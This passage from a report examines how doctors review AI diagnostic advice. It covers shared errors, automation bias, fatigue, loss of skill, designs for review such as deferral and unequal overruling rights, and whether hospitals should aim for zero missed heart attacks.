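Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that a hospital should measure this overlap before it adopts a language model. In their invented example, a hospital checks 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong in 8% of them, the model alone in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, about half as many. By the formula above, a correlation of only 0.1 is enough to produce this difference.

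The example is hypothetical, and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a count for its own cases. They cite a 1986 software engineering experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and researchers ran a million tests on each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. A likely reason is that some inputs are harder for everyone. In mammography, for example, tumours that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for software. In chest pain, the hard case might be someone with a normal ECG, a low first troponin and pain that feels like indigestion.

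Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 written cases in which the errors of doctors and language models overlapped less than the errors of two models. By that measure, a doctor seems to be a better check on a model than another model would be.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) comes close to directly measuring how often doctors and an AI assistant make the same errors. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all of them deliberately difficult cases. The assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some consultations. When the assistant was wrong, doctors made the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they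 could not.

The 17-point difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it measures how often doctors adopted a bad suggestion, but more than two-thirds of the shared errors would have happened without that influence. The set-up may explain some of those errors, because the assistant had only the information that came up in the doctor's own conversation. If a doctor never asked whether the pain came on with exertion, neither the doctor nor the assistant had the answer. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The research team included someone from Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

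### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence or judgement should have overruled it. Researchers usually test for it by planting errors in the machine's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes such a test, which Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six.

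Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases. Those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3% and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases. The second group's averages include cases where the advice was sound. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians still put the right diagnosis first in most of those cases, about 62%.

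Because every physician had access to advice, the trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. Some of the gap between the groups may come from help that the second group did not get. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment with the same problem. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

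| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was wrong.

An older trial, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), did include an unaided baseline. Clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, who might have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. MDedge reports that the clinicians were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and that 226 saw an explanation with each AI prediction while 231 did not. Compared with the baseline, accuracy rose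 by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw sound predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when the predictions were systematically biased, and explanations did little to offset this drop.

On those figures, the gains and losses in accuracy would cancel out if about 28% of the advice were biased. This estimate is rough, because a real program's errors may be easier or harder to spot than the planted ones. But it suggests that a program can be wrong fairly often and still improve doctors' average accuracy, even while causing errors they would not have made alone.

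Doctors in ordinary practice may be less suggestible. In a randomised trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could hardly do better than chance at telling from physicians' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot. The physicians were evidently not copying its text wholesale. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial can't show how many the physicians would have caught. In a study by Mahdavi (2026), cardiologists commonly rejected the software's advice, mostly because, they said, it couldn't take account of a patient's history and other illnesses. Such independent evidence makes a human check worth having. However, cardiologists with more confidence in AI tools had to be surer of their own diagnosis before they would disregard the software.

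### Forty heart sounds and a failing program

A program can also work well for months and then start to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated such a failure with heart sounds. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with a program's help. The researchers told them that the program had been 96% accurate when its makers tested it. In the experiment, it classified nine of the first ten recordings correctly, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

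Half of the participants saw the program's answer before they heard the recording. The others had to listen and give their own answer first, and could revise it after seeing the program's.

The participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of recordings to 58% in the last. Someone who always followed the program would have scored 90% in the first block and zero in the last, so every correct answer in the last block meant rejecting the program's advice.

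They would still have done better alone in the last three blocks. The evidence comes from the group that judged first, whose members recorded an unaided answer every time. Their unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate as the experiment went on, but their final answers did. In the last block, their final answers were 52% accurate, which is about chance.

The group that saw the program's answer first did better in the last block, at 65%, although the researchers had expected judging first to protect people from the program's errors. With 24 people in each group, the gap of 12.5 percentage points has a standard error of about seven, so judging first may have made no difference. Many participants who had reached the right answer still gave it up.

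Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the program had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. As the program got worse, their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the program. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves rather than the program.

In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. This mismatch was an extra warning sign, which makes it harder to say what caused the overall drop. But the group that judged first saw the same mismatch before it got any advice, and its unaided accuracy held up. Real malfunctions may be subtler than this one, in which the program's accuracy fell from 90% to zero within 40 recordings. A doctor at the bedside could also examine the patient.

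### Right answers gained and lost

Sound advice from a machine can make physicians more accurate. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a language-model system that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

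From the published counts, one can work out who was right before the physicians saw the model's answer.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

If their errors had been independent, the physician and the model would have been wrong together about 27 times. They were wrong together 44 times, which gives a correlation of about 0.15 between their errors. Physicians were right on about 71% of all the questions but only 52% of those the model got wrong, where a check was most needed.

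The table also shows that the final answer was correct in 31 of the 92 cases the model got wrong, or about one in three. In the 48 of those cases where the physician was initially right, physicians kept their answer 31 times and abandoned it 17 times (35%). In the other 44, where the physician was also wrong at first, physicians never corrected their answer.

Physicians also rejected correct advice. When they were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer in 110 of 171 cases and kept their own in the other 61. In six more cases, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one even though the model was right. The model alone would have scored 87.5%, nearly five points more than the physicians with its help, because the physicians corrected 31 of its errors but gave wrong answers in 67 cases where it was right.

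That comparison probably makes the model look better than it is, because the questions came from public test sets that may have been in its training data. On newer cases that required a written answer, a version of CORA built on the same family of models was right only 62% of the time. Some of the physicians' gain may also have come from thinking about each question twice.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) found even larger gains. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images, then did so again three months later with a program's predictions. Junior residents improved from 54.4% to 86.6%, senior residents from 65.0% to 93.8% and professors from 78.7% to 89.7%. The program alone scored 95.0%, higher than any group scored with its help.

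When a clinician's diagnosis differed from the program's, the clinician adopted the program's answer 79% of the time. Professors did so only 66% of the time and ended up less accurate than senior residents. When a program is nearly always right, the independence that would protect doctors from its errors makes them less accurate overall. The images favored the program, though, because Yi and colleagues used only those on which two experts agreed completely and left out normal ears.

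A hospital that has a person review the software's output can thus get better decisions than its doctors made before, but worse ones than the software would have made alone. A meta-analysis cited by Amoei and colleagues found that teams of clinicians and language models did not reliably outperform the better of the two working alone. None of these experiments weighted missed disease more heavily than false alarms, and none was about heart attacks.

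### Why errors get past a competent reviewer

Reviewers find it hard to keep looking for rare errors. Only four of the HEART score's 405 clearances in the first table are wrong, so a doctor who reviews ten in a shift would see a wrong one about once every ten shifts and might never learn that it was wrong. Suppose this doctor recognises three of the four errors but also doubts 10% of the 401 correct clearances. The doctor would then overrule the score 43 times and be right three times, and most people would learn from that experience to stop overruling it.

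The experiments can't fully reproduce review when errors are rare. Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of one group's cases, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong. People who see errors that often may become wary, so reviewers may do worse when only one clearance in 100 is wrong. But the planted errors may have been unusually convincing, and so harder to catch.

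Time pressure matters because agreeing is quicker than checking. A doctor has to return to the patient, retake the history and reread the ECG to check a low-risk score properly, while signing takes a few seconds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. In the ear study, clinicians could spend up to a minute on each image, but the median was three seconds, with or without the program's predictions.

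*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, but notes that the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly. The dermatology experiment provides some evidence about citations. In 48 cases, the physician was right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the model's answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they saw no such support.

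Some of that difference may reflect reverse causation, because physicians already inclined to accept an answer might have judged its sources more favorably. The same pattern appeared when the model was right, with physicians adopting its correct answer in 77% of cases where they thought a source supported it and 34% where they did not. Citations therefore helped and misled physicians through the same process, and when a model attaches plausible sources to its errors, physicians lose one of the better clues that an answer is wrong.

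Other kinds of explanation have had little effect, good or bad. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they had a program's predictions. Highlighting the parts of the scan that had influenced the program raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase could be due to chance.

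Whether a reviewer catches an error also depends on what the error looks like. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a preprint on a trial at a children's emergency department. A language model drafted the discharge papers for 58 children, and doctors edited 48 of the drafts before signing. They removed 18 of the 22 statements the model had added without support in the record, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

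A doctor who remembers the patient is more likely to notice an invented statement than a wrongly expanded abbreviation, because the wrong expansion is often plausible. In a cardiac patient's notes, for instance, "MI" can stand for myocardial infarction or mitral insufficiency, a leaking valve, and either could fit the summary. The trial took place at a single hospital, and none of the errors left in the final records was serious. But the doctors changed 83% of the drafts, and a hospital that counted only those edits might have concluded that review was working well.

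### Tired doctors, unused software and lost skills

Automation bias requires a doctor who looks at the software's advice, and some doctors stop looking over a long shift. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a system that combines several language models. Researchers followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the system. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, yet doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

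With each additional hour on shift, the odds that a doctor would open the software fell by 28%. If a doctor had a 60% chance of using it at the start of a shift and the odds kept falling at that rate, the chance after eight hours would be about 10%. Doctors would then rarely get the second check late in a shift, when they might be tired and need it most. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which fatigue and burnout were each associated with self-reported major errors.

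Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but crowding or a backlog of patients could also explain it, since both may correlate with hours on shift. Tiredness within a shift also can't explain why use fell from week to week. That decline looks more like the novelty wearing off or doctors finding that the system saved them little time. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Doctors kept using the system for some tasks, particularly when consulting radiologists.

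Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, reports on a large trial in British general practice. Introducing an AI-enabled stethoscope did not significantly increase the number of heart failure diagnoses, mainly because many doctors did not use it consistently. Doctors who used it as intended diagnosed heart conditions faster and more often, although doctors who persist with a new device may also differ from the others in other ways.

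When software shows its answer automatically, a tired doctor may be more likely to accept it than to ignore it. None of the experiments above varied fatigue, so this is a guess. The heart-sound study gave participants a break after 20 recordings, and in the dermatology study each physician answered only 16 questions. A doctor at the end of a night shift will probably do worse than the people in these studies.

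Over the years, a reviewer may also lose the skill that makes the review useful. A doctor who seldom interprets an ECG without a printed diagnosis gets less practice, and trainees may never acquire the skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who rely on a model for answers may become worse at listing possible diagnoses and revising them as new facts arrive, but most of the papers it cites for this are opinion pieces and surveys. Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), in *Chest auscultation*, have a similar worry about listening to hearts and lungs. They think doctors could instead improve their listening by comparing what they hear with the machine's reading.

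In the formula at the start of this section, a loss of skill raises the doctor's own missed-case rate, *b*. It could also raise the correlation if doctors learn the machine's mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which people classified tissue images for an invented disease with help from a program that repeatedly made the same kind of error. The classification rule was simple and people could apply it well without help, but those who had worked with the program kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

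In the 2026 experiments, a warning that AI can be wrong reduced this effect. But people who had the warning and the faulty program still made more errors than people who had no program. The first of these experiments used university students, and participants could not draw on clinical experience because the disease was made up. If practising doctors pick up a program's errors in the same way, a hospital that switched the program off would not get back the independent judgement its doctors had before.

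## How should human review be arranged?

Adding a doctor at the end of a program's workflow may give little protection, and over time the doctor may lose some independent judgement. A hospital can instead change who gives an opinion first, which cases a doctor sees and who may overrule whom. The table compares four designs.

| Design | How it works | Errors that get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
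| Advice before | The doctor sees the program's answer, then judges | Wrong advice that the doctor accepts | Little extra time |
| Advice after | The doctor judges, sees the program's answer, then may revise | Wrong advice that changes the doctor's mind, and errors that both make | An unaided assessment of every patient |
| Two independent opinions | Doctor and program judge separately, and a third person settles disagreements | Errors that both make | Another doctor's time for every disagreement |
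| Deferral | The program decides clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a doctor | Errors the program makes with confidence | A doctor's time for every uncertain case |

### Advice before or after the doctor's own judgement

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared giving doctors an AI model's analysis before they answered with giving it afterwards. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The researchers had instructed the model, a version of GPT-4, to set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor. One group of 27 saw the model's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered using their usual resources, such as Google, and could revise their answers after seeing the analysis. Graders who did not know the source of each answer scored the diagnoses,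 the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

Doctors scored 75% with their usual resources, 82% when they saw the model's advice after giving their own answer, and 85% when they saw it before. The model alone scored 87%, not significantly different from the doctors who saw its advice. (The paper's summary gives the model's score as 90%, apparently the median.) So the trial found no sign that adding a doctor improved on the model.

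The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it later (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). When the advice came later, it raised the score on those items in 52 cases and lowered it in 12 (8%). The researchers did not plant errors in the advice, so the trial can't show which order better protects doctors from wrong advice.

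*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether doctors should diagnose a case before seeing a program's answer. The program, PULSE, had the right leading diagnosis in 47 of 82 difficult hormone-disorder cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then saw the program's answer and could revise their own. Three other junior specialists and three residents had its answer from the start. Accuracy was similar, at 48% to 56% for the doctors who judged first and 45% to 62% for the others.

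The two groups differed more on the 35 cases that PULSE got wrong. The published percentages imply that the doctors who judged first were each right in the end in at most three of these cases, while those who had advice from the start were each right in three to 14. If judging first protected doctors' independence, the doctors who did so should have done better here. But the doctors who had advice from the start also gave more wrong answers when PULSE was right, in six to 20 cases each. The groups were small and differed in experience, so the order of advice may not explain the contrast.

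Judging before seeing the advice did not protect people in the heart-sound study either. But it gives the hospital a record of what its doctors can do unaided and of every right answer they later abandon. The extra time is modest. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors averaged 688 seconds per case when advice came after their own judgment and 631 when it came before.

### When the doctor's opinion misleads the model

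If a doctor types an opinion into a language model before asking for advice, the model may repeat it. Everett and colleagues checked for this in 58 cases. When the input included the doctor's three diagnoses, the model's own list contained all three in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the input left them out. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's opinion in the prompt affected the diagnoses given by 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. The share of answers that included the right diagnosis fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points when the prompt contained a misleading opinion that omitted it, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. A good opinion raised the share by 20.4 points, although some of that gain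 probably came from models copying the opinion.

The misleading opinions also included harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that clinicians had judged potentially fatal, compared with 26% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three and may do better. Telling the model that the doctor was unsure recovered the lost accuracy in the three models where the researchers tried it. A simpler approach would be to give the model only the patient's record and show it the doctor's opinion after it has answered.

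### A third person to settle disagreements

If neither the doctor nor the model sees the other's opinion, their disagreements can show where an error is likely. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, either the physician or the model was right, but not both, in 219 of 736 answers. If a third person settled all 219 correctly, accuracy would reach 94%, but that person would have to settle 171 (78%) correctly just to match the model alone.

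This design needs a lot of staff time, especially when the two opinions are more independent, because the third person then has more disagreements to settle. Suppose again that a doctor and a program each miss 5% of the 100 people with ACS and wrongly flag 20% of the 900 without it. If their errors are independent, they disagree about roughly 300 of the 1,000 patients. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, they disagree about only 150, but they miss more of the same cases.

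Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a similar arrangement in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* to grade AI systems' decisions. Three people with clinical backgrounds scored each decision separately, and a senior physician settled wide disagreements. In a pilot, ten such graders judged whether 50 errors could cause moderate or severe harm, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.16). A hospital that adopts this design should therefore expect experienced clinicians to disagree on many of the disputed cases too.

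### A traffic light for advice

A hospital can also keep the order of opinions the same and warn doctors when advice looks doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosis assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. According to the trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2026), the light was red if that rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green at 100% and orange in between.

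The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This does not show that they detected more of the wrong advice, because neither registered outcome (the reasoning score and the accuracy of the leading diagnosis) measured how often physicians noticed errors. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points on each, but some of it may have come from physicians trusting sound advice more readily.

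The light also works only if the other models detect the error. The researchers planted these errors. In real use, several models may make the same mistake, and the light would then be green.

### How deferral works, and who does the work

In deferral, the program estimates how likely each patient is to have ACS, and the hospital sets two cut-offs. The program clears patients below the lower cut-off and flags those above the upper one, and a doctor reviews everyone in between.

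The invented bell-curve test from earlier in this report can show the workload. With a single cut-off, it missed ten of the 100 people with ACS and raised 213 false alarms. Suppose the hospital uses two cut-offs instead, the lower at the centre of the curve for people without ACS and the upper at the centre of the curve for people with it. Suppose also that each review takes 12 minutes, slightly longer than doctors spent on a written case in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

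| What happens to the patient | Has ACS | Does not have ACS | Errors the program would make with one cut-off | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program clears | 2 | 450 | 2 missed cases | 0 |
| Doctor reviews | 48 | 430 | 8 missed cases, 193 false alarms | 96 |
| Program flags | 50 | 20 | 20 false alarms | 0 |

A doctor who spends 96 hours on review, compared with 200 for reviewing everyone, sees eight of the ten people the program would have missed. The other two go home without review. If the doctor misses 10% of the 48 people with ACS and wrongly keeps a quarter of the 430 without it, there are seven missed cases and 128 false alarms in total. For a doctor to see the last two people as well, the hospital would have to lower its cut-off until 328 more patients needed review, which would take another 66 hours.

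Real ECG data show the same pattern. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) reports on a program that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The program made 3,873 errors in 15,377 cases. Sending the half of cases with the least certain predictions to a reviewer would leave 689 of those errors unreviewed, 648 of them missed cases and 41 false alarms. Another rule sent just as many cases to review, but chose them by the likely consequences of an error as well as by uncertainty. It left 473 missed cases and 262 false alarms unreviewed. A hospital that worries more about missed cases than false alarms might prefer that rule, even though it leaves more errors in total.

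Deferral works only if the program can detect its own uncertainty. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), human judges identified cases where a medical language model should have declined to answer because the question lacked important information. The model declined in only 13% of those cases.

Telling doctors that a program has deferred to them can also change their judgment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. Clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time without the program, 50% when it gave them wrong predictions, and 55% when it withheld those predictions and told them it was deferring to them.

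The gap between 55% and 62% could be due to chance. But clinicians failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% without a program. Unnecessary treatments did not increase. When the program didn't mention a condition, clinicians may have assumed the patient didn't have it, although they had confirmed beforehand that an omission didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice and by only two points among those who had, so training might help.

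If the doctor in the 1,000-patient example reacted in the same way and missed about a third more of the people with ACS, the total number of missed cases would rise from seven to nine. The program alone would have missed ten. A hospital might avoid this by sending uncertain cases to a doctor without mentioning the program.

Reviewers also have limited capacity. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models deferred cases as a queue, so the downside of deferring one more depends on how many are already waiting. If eight patients with chest pain arrive together and one doctor reviews them for 12 minutes each, the eighth waits 84 minutes. For someone with a blocked artery, that delay could do as much harm as a wrong diagnosis.

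### Who may overrule whom

For chest pain, a hospital could make it easier to raise an alarm than to cancel one. Any nurse, doctor or program could escalate a patient's care, but cancelling the escalation would require a new objective result, such as a repeat troponin test, rather than a second look at the same evidence.

The first table in this report can illustrate the trade-off in letting a reviewer cancel alarms as well as raise them. Suppose a reviewer recognises three of the four people with ACS whom the HEART score missed, but also escalates 40 people without ACS. If the same reviewer could also cancel alarms, they would correctly cancel 150 of the 499 false ones and wrongly cancel two of the 96 real ones.

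| Rule | People with ACS sent home | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 4 | 499 |
| Reviewer may escalate or cancel freely | 3 | 389 |
| Reviewer may escalate, but needs a new test to cancel | 1 | 539 |

Compared with free overruling, the unequal rule prevents two missed cases and adds 150 false alarms, or 75 for each missed case prevented. Most of these false alarms should be brief. In the troponin study of 1,320 patients described earlier, two samples ruled out 72% of the people who were not having a heart attack. At that rate, the repeat test would clear 108 of the 150 within a few hours, and the other 42 would stay longer. More than 42 would probably stay, because people with high HEART scores tend to be older and more often have raised troponin for other reasons.

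The test also has to suit the suspected condition and its urgency. Troponin can't rule out unstable angina, so a patient with a worrying history may still need a scan or a stress test. When an ECG suggests a blocked artery, the new evidence has to come from a faster test than troponin, such as a repeat ECG or an ultrasound of the heart.

Some software is accurate enough to raise an alarm but misses too many cases to rule out disease. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* cites a study of 200 ECGs that ambulance crews recorded. The software correctly cleared all 100 patients without a STEMI but detected only 58 of the 100 with one. A hospital could reasonably act on that program's alarms, but it would be dangerous to dismiss a paramedic's concern because the program found no STEMI.

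Hospitals already disagree about whether a doctor must look at an ECG that the machine labels normal. Reading every chest pain patient's ECG within ten minutes constantly interrupts doctors' care of other patients. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"* cites four publications that support letting doctors skip these ECGs, but disputes their conclusion. In *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG*, Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues (2023) compared the machine's readings of 2,275 ECGs from one emergency department with cardiologists' readings. This method can't reveal a blocked artery that both missed.

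### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues argue that reviewers need both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it. For chest pain, that understanding depends on seeing the raw evidence. A doctor who sees only "low risk, 3 points" can check the addition, but needs to see the ECG tracing, the timed troponin values, and the patient to find out whether the score is wrong.

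Reviewers also need enough time and regular breaks. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists detected 78% of cancers at the start of a session and 66% after reading 100 mammograms without a break. The share of cancers they missed rose by about half, from 22% to 34%. A hospital could limit cases per session and count review as part of a doctor's workload, so that nobody has to fit it in between patients. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people accept more wrong advice, and suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

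A reviewer with authority can keep a patient in hospital or order another test without first persuading anyone. The hospital also has to assign the review to a particular person, because otherwise everyone who handles a case may assume that someone else has checked it.

Without feedback on outcomes, reviewers can't learn which of their decisions were wrong. When a program defers some cases to doctors, the hospital tends to learn the right answer only for those cases, so the errors the program makes with high confidence stay hidden. Chen and colleagues addressed a similar problem by having senior physicians recheck a random 10% of the decisions that had not caused a dispute. In the 1,000-patient example, rechecking 10% of the 452 patients the program cleared would take nine hours. But it would find about one missed case per 4,400 incoming patients, even if the auditor recognised every error.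 Contacting all cleared patients after 30 days would reveal far more missed cases.

A hospital can use planted test cases to measure how often reviewers catch errors. It can take old records with known outcomes, attach a wrong recommendation to each and mix them in with the usual work, as long as no real patient's care depends on the answer. If a team catches 14 of 20 planted errors, its catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. Twenty cases are enough to identify a team that approves almost everything, but distinguishing a good team from an average one would take hundreds. Reviewers who know about the tests may be more careful than usual.

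### Corrections that introduce new risks

If an AI system is going to keep advising on the same patient, a reviewer who catches an error has to tell the system about it. Chen and colleagues published a study of this step in November 2026. They gave AI systems the records of 300 patients, most of them heart patients, in stages as new results came in. At each stage, the systems recommended tests, treatments and where the patient should go.

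Reviewing only the final diagnosis would have missed much of the potential harm. At a Chinese teaching hospital, when a system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55% of cases still included at least one recommendation that could have caused moderate or severe harm. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 35%. The most common failure was leaving out something urgent.

The researchers then took 150 errors and continued each case from the same point with different feedback. When they told the system only that its decision was unacceptable and asked it to reconsider, it fixed the error 25% of the time. When they explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it, the system fixed the error 74% of the time. A reviewer who can only reject a decision will therefore often get the same mistake back.

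But within the next two stages, the systems made a new, unrelated recommendation that could cause harm after 30% of the detailed corrections, compared with 20% of the bare rejections. The corrections themselves were seldom wrong, but the systems appear to have kept relying on them after new results had made them out of date. For example, a reviewer might correctly tell a system to treat a patient's chest pain as a heart attack, and the system might keep recommending blood thinners after a scan has shown a torn aorta.

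Bare rejection left three-quarters of the original errors in place, so it was not safer overall. But only 40% of the detailed corrections both fixed the error and led to no new danger in the next two stages. No patient received any of this treatment, and the exact percentages are uncertain because clinicians agreed poorly about harm. Even so, a hospital that uses such a system should have someone review the patient again when the next troponin result or scan arrives, even if the first correction appears to have worked.

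## What error standard could take the place of zero?

No matter how a hospital arranges its reviews, it will still send home some people who are having heart attacks, and someone has to decide how many is too many. Some people in the patient-safety movement reject that question because they believe hospitals should aim for zero harm.

### The case for zero

Zero harm has been an official aim in the United States since 2011, when the first National Quality Strategy made it a goal for health care providers "whenever possible". *In defense of zero harm*, by a physician at Press Ganey, a company that advises hospitals, calls the goal aspirational. The physician once thought it implausible, but came to believe that aiming for "only a little harm" does not push hospitals to change. Kamran Abbasi, editor of *The BMJ*, cites research that found harm in 12% of patients across medical care settings,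 about half of it preventable.

The goal of zero errors has worked best against procedural errors, such as leaving a sponge inside a patient, transfusing the wrong blood or infecting someone through a tube in a large vein. Staff know which steps prevent these errors, and taking those steps harms nobody else. Hospitals that made the steps routine have greatly reduced infections from such tubes. They would have had less reason to try if they had declared their old infection rate acceptable.

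Supporters of a zero-error standard also fear that any stated allowance will become an excuse. Suppose a hospital sees 500 heart attacks a year and allows itself to miss 2% of them, or ten. If it has missed six by November, its managers may feel no need to investigate the seventh, even if a nurse raised the alarm and nobody listened.

### Why critics reject zero for diagnosis

Doctors have no check like a surgical team's sponge count to tell them whether a patient with a normal ECG and a low troponin is having a heart attack, and extra caution adds false alarms. Mercatus Center's *How Zero-Harm Policies Hurt Patients and Clinicians* argues against a zero-harm standard on the grounds that a hospital could easily meet it by giving no care. Similarly, a hospital could avoid missing heart attacks by sending nobody home.

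Critics also worry about blame. Cohen (2023) argues that zero harm has had unintended consequences and calls for a "just culture" that treats human error as morally neutral and changes the system instead of punishing the individual. Staff who expect punishment have a reason not to report errors, and hospitals often learn about errors only through reports. Stockwell, Kayes and Thomas (2022), in *Patient safety*, would replace zero with goals for learning and resilience.

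Something similar happened with waiting times at the US Veterans Health Administration, which required its facilities to offer appointments within 14 days. Many lacked the resources, and employees manipulated records so that the facilities appeared to meet the target. A target of zero missed heart attacks would be even easier to fake, since a hospital that never contacts patients after sending them home will find very few misses. These arguments, like Press Ganey's case for zero, come mostly from experience and commentary rather than trials.

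Chest pain care involves both kinds of error, so a hospital can use a different approach for each. A program breaks a rule that software can enforce if it clears a patient on a single troponin sample taken an hour after the pain began, or if it applies one manufacturer's cut-off to another's test. Zero is a sensible limit for those errors, but not for missed heart attacks in people whose tests showed no sign of one.

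### Four alternatives, and a case that defeats each

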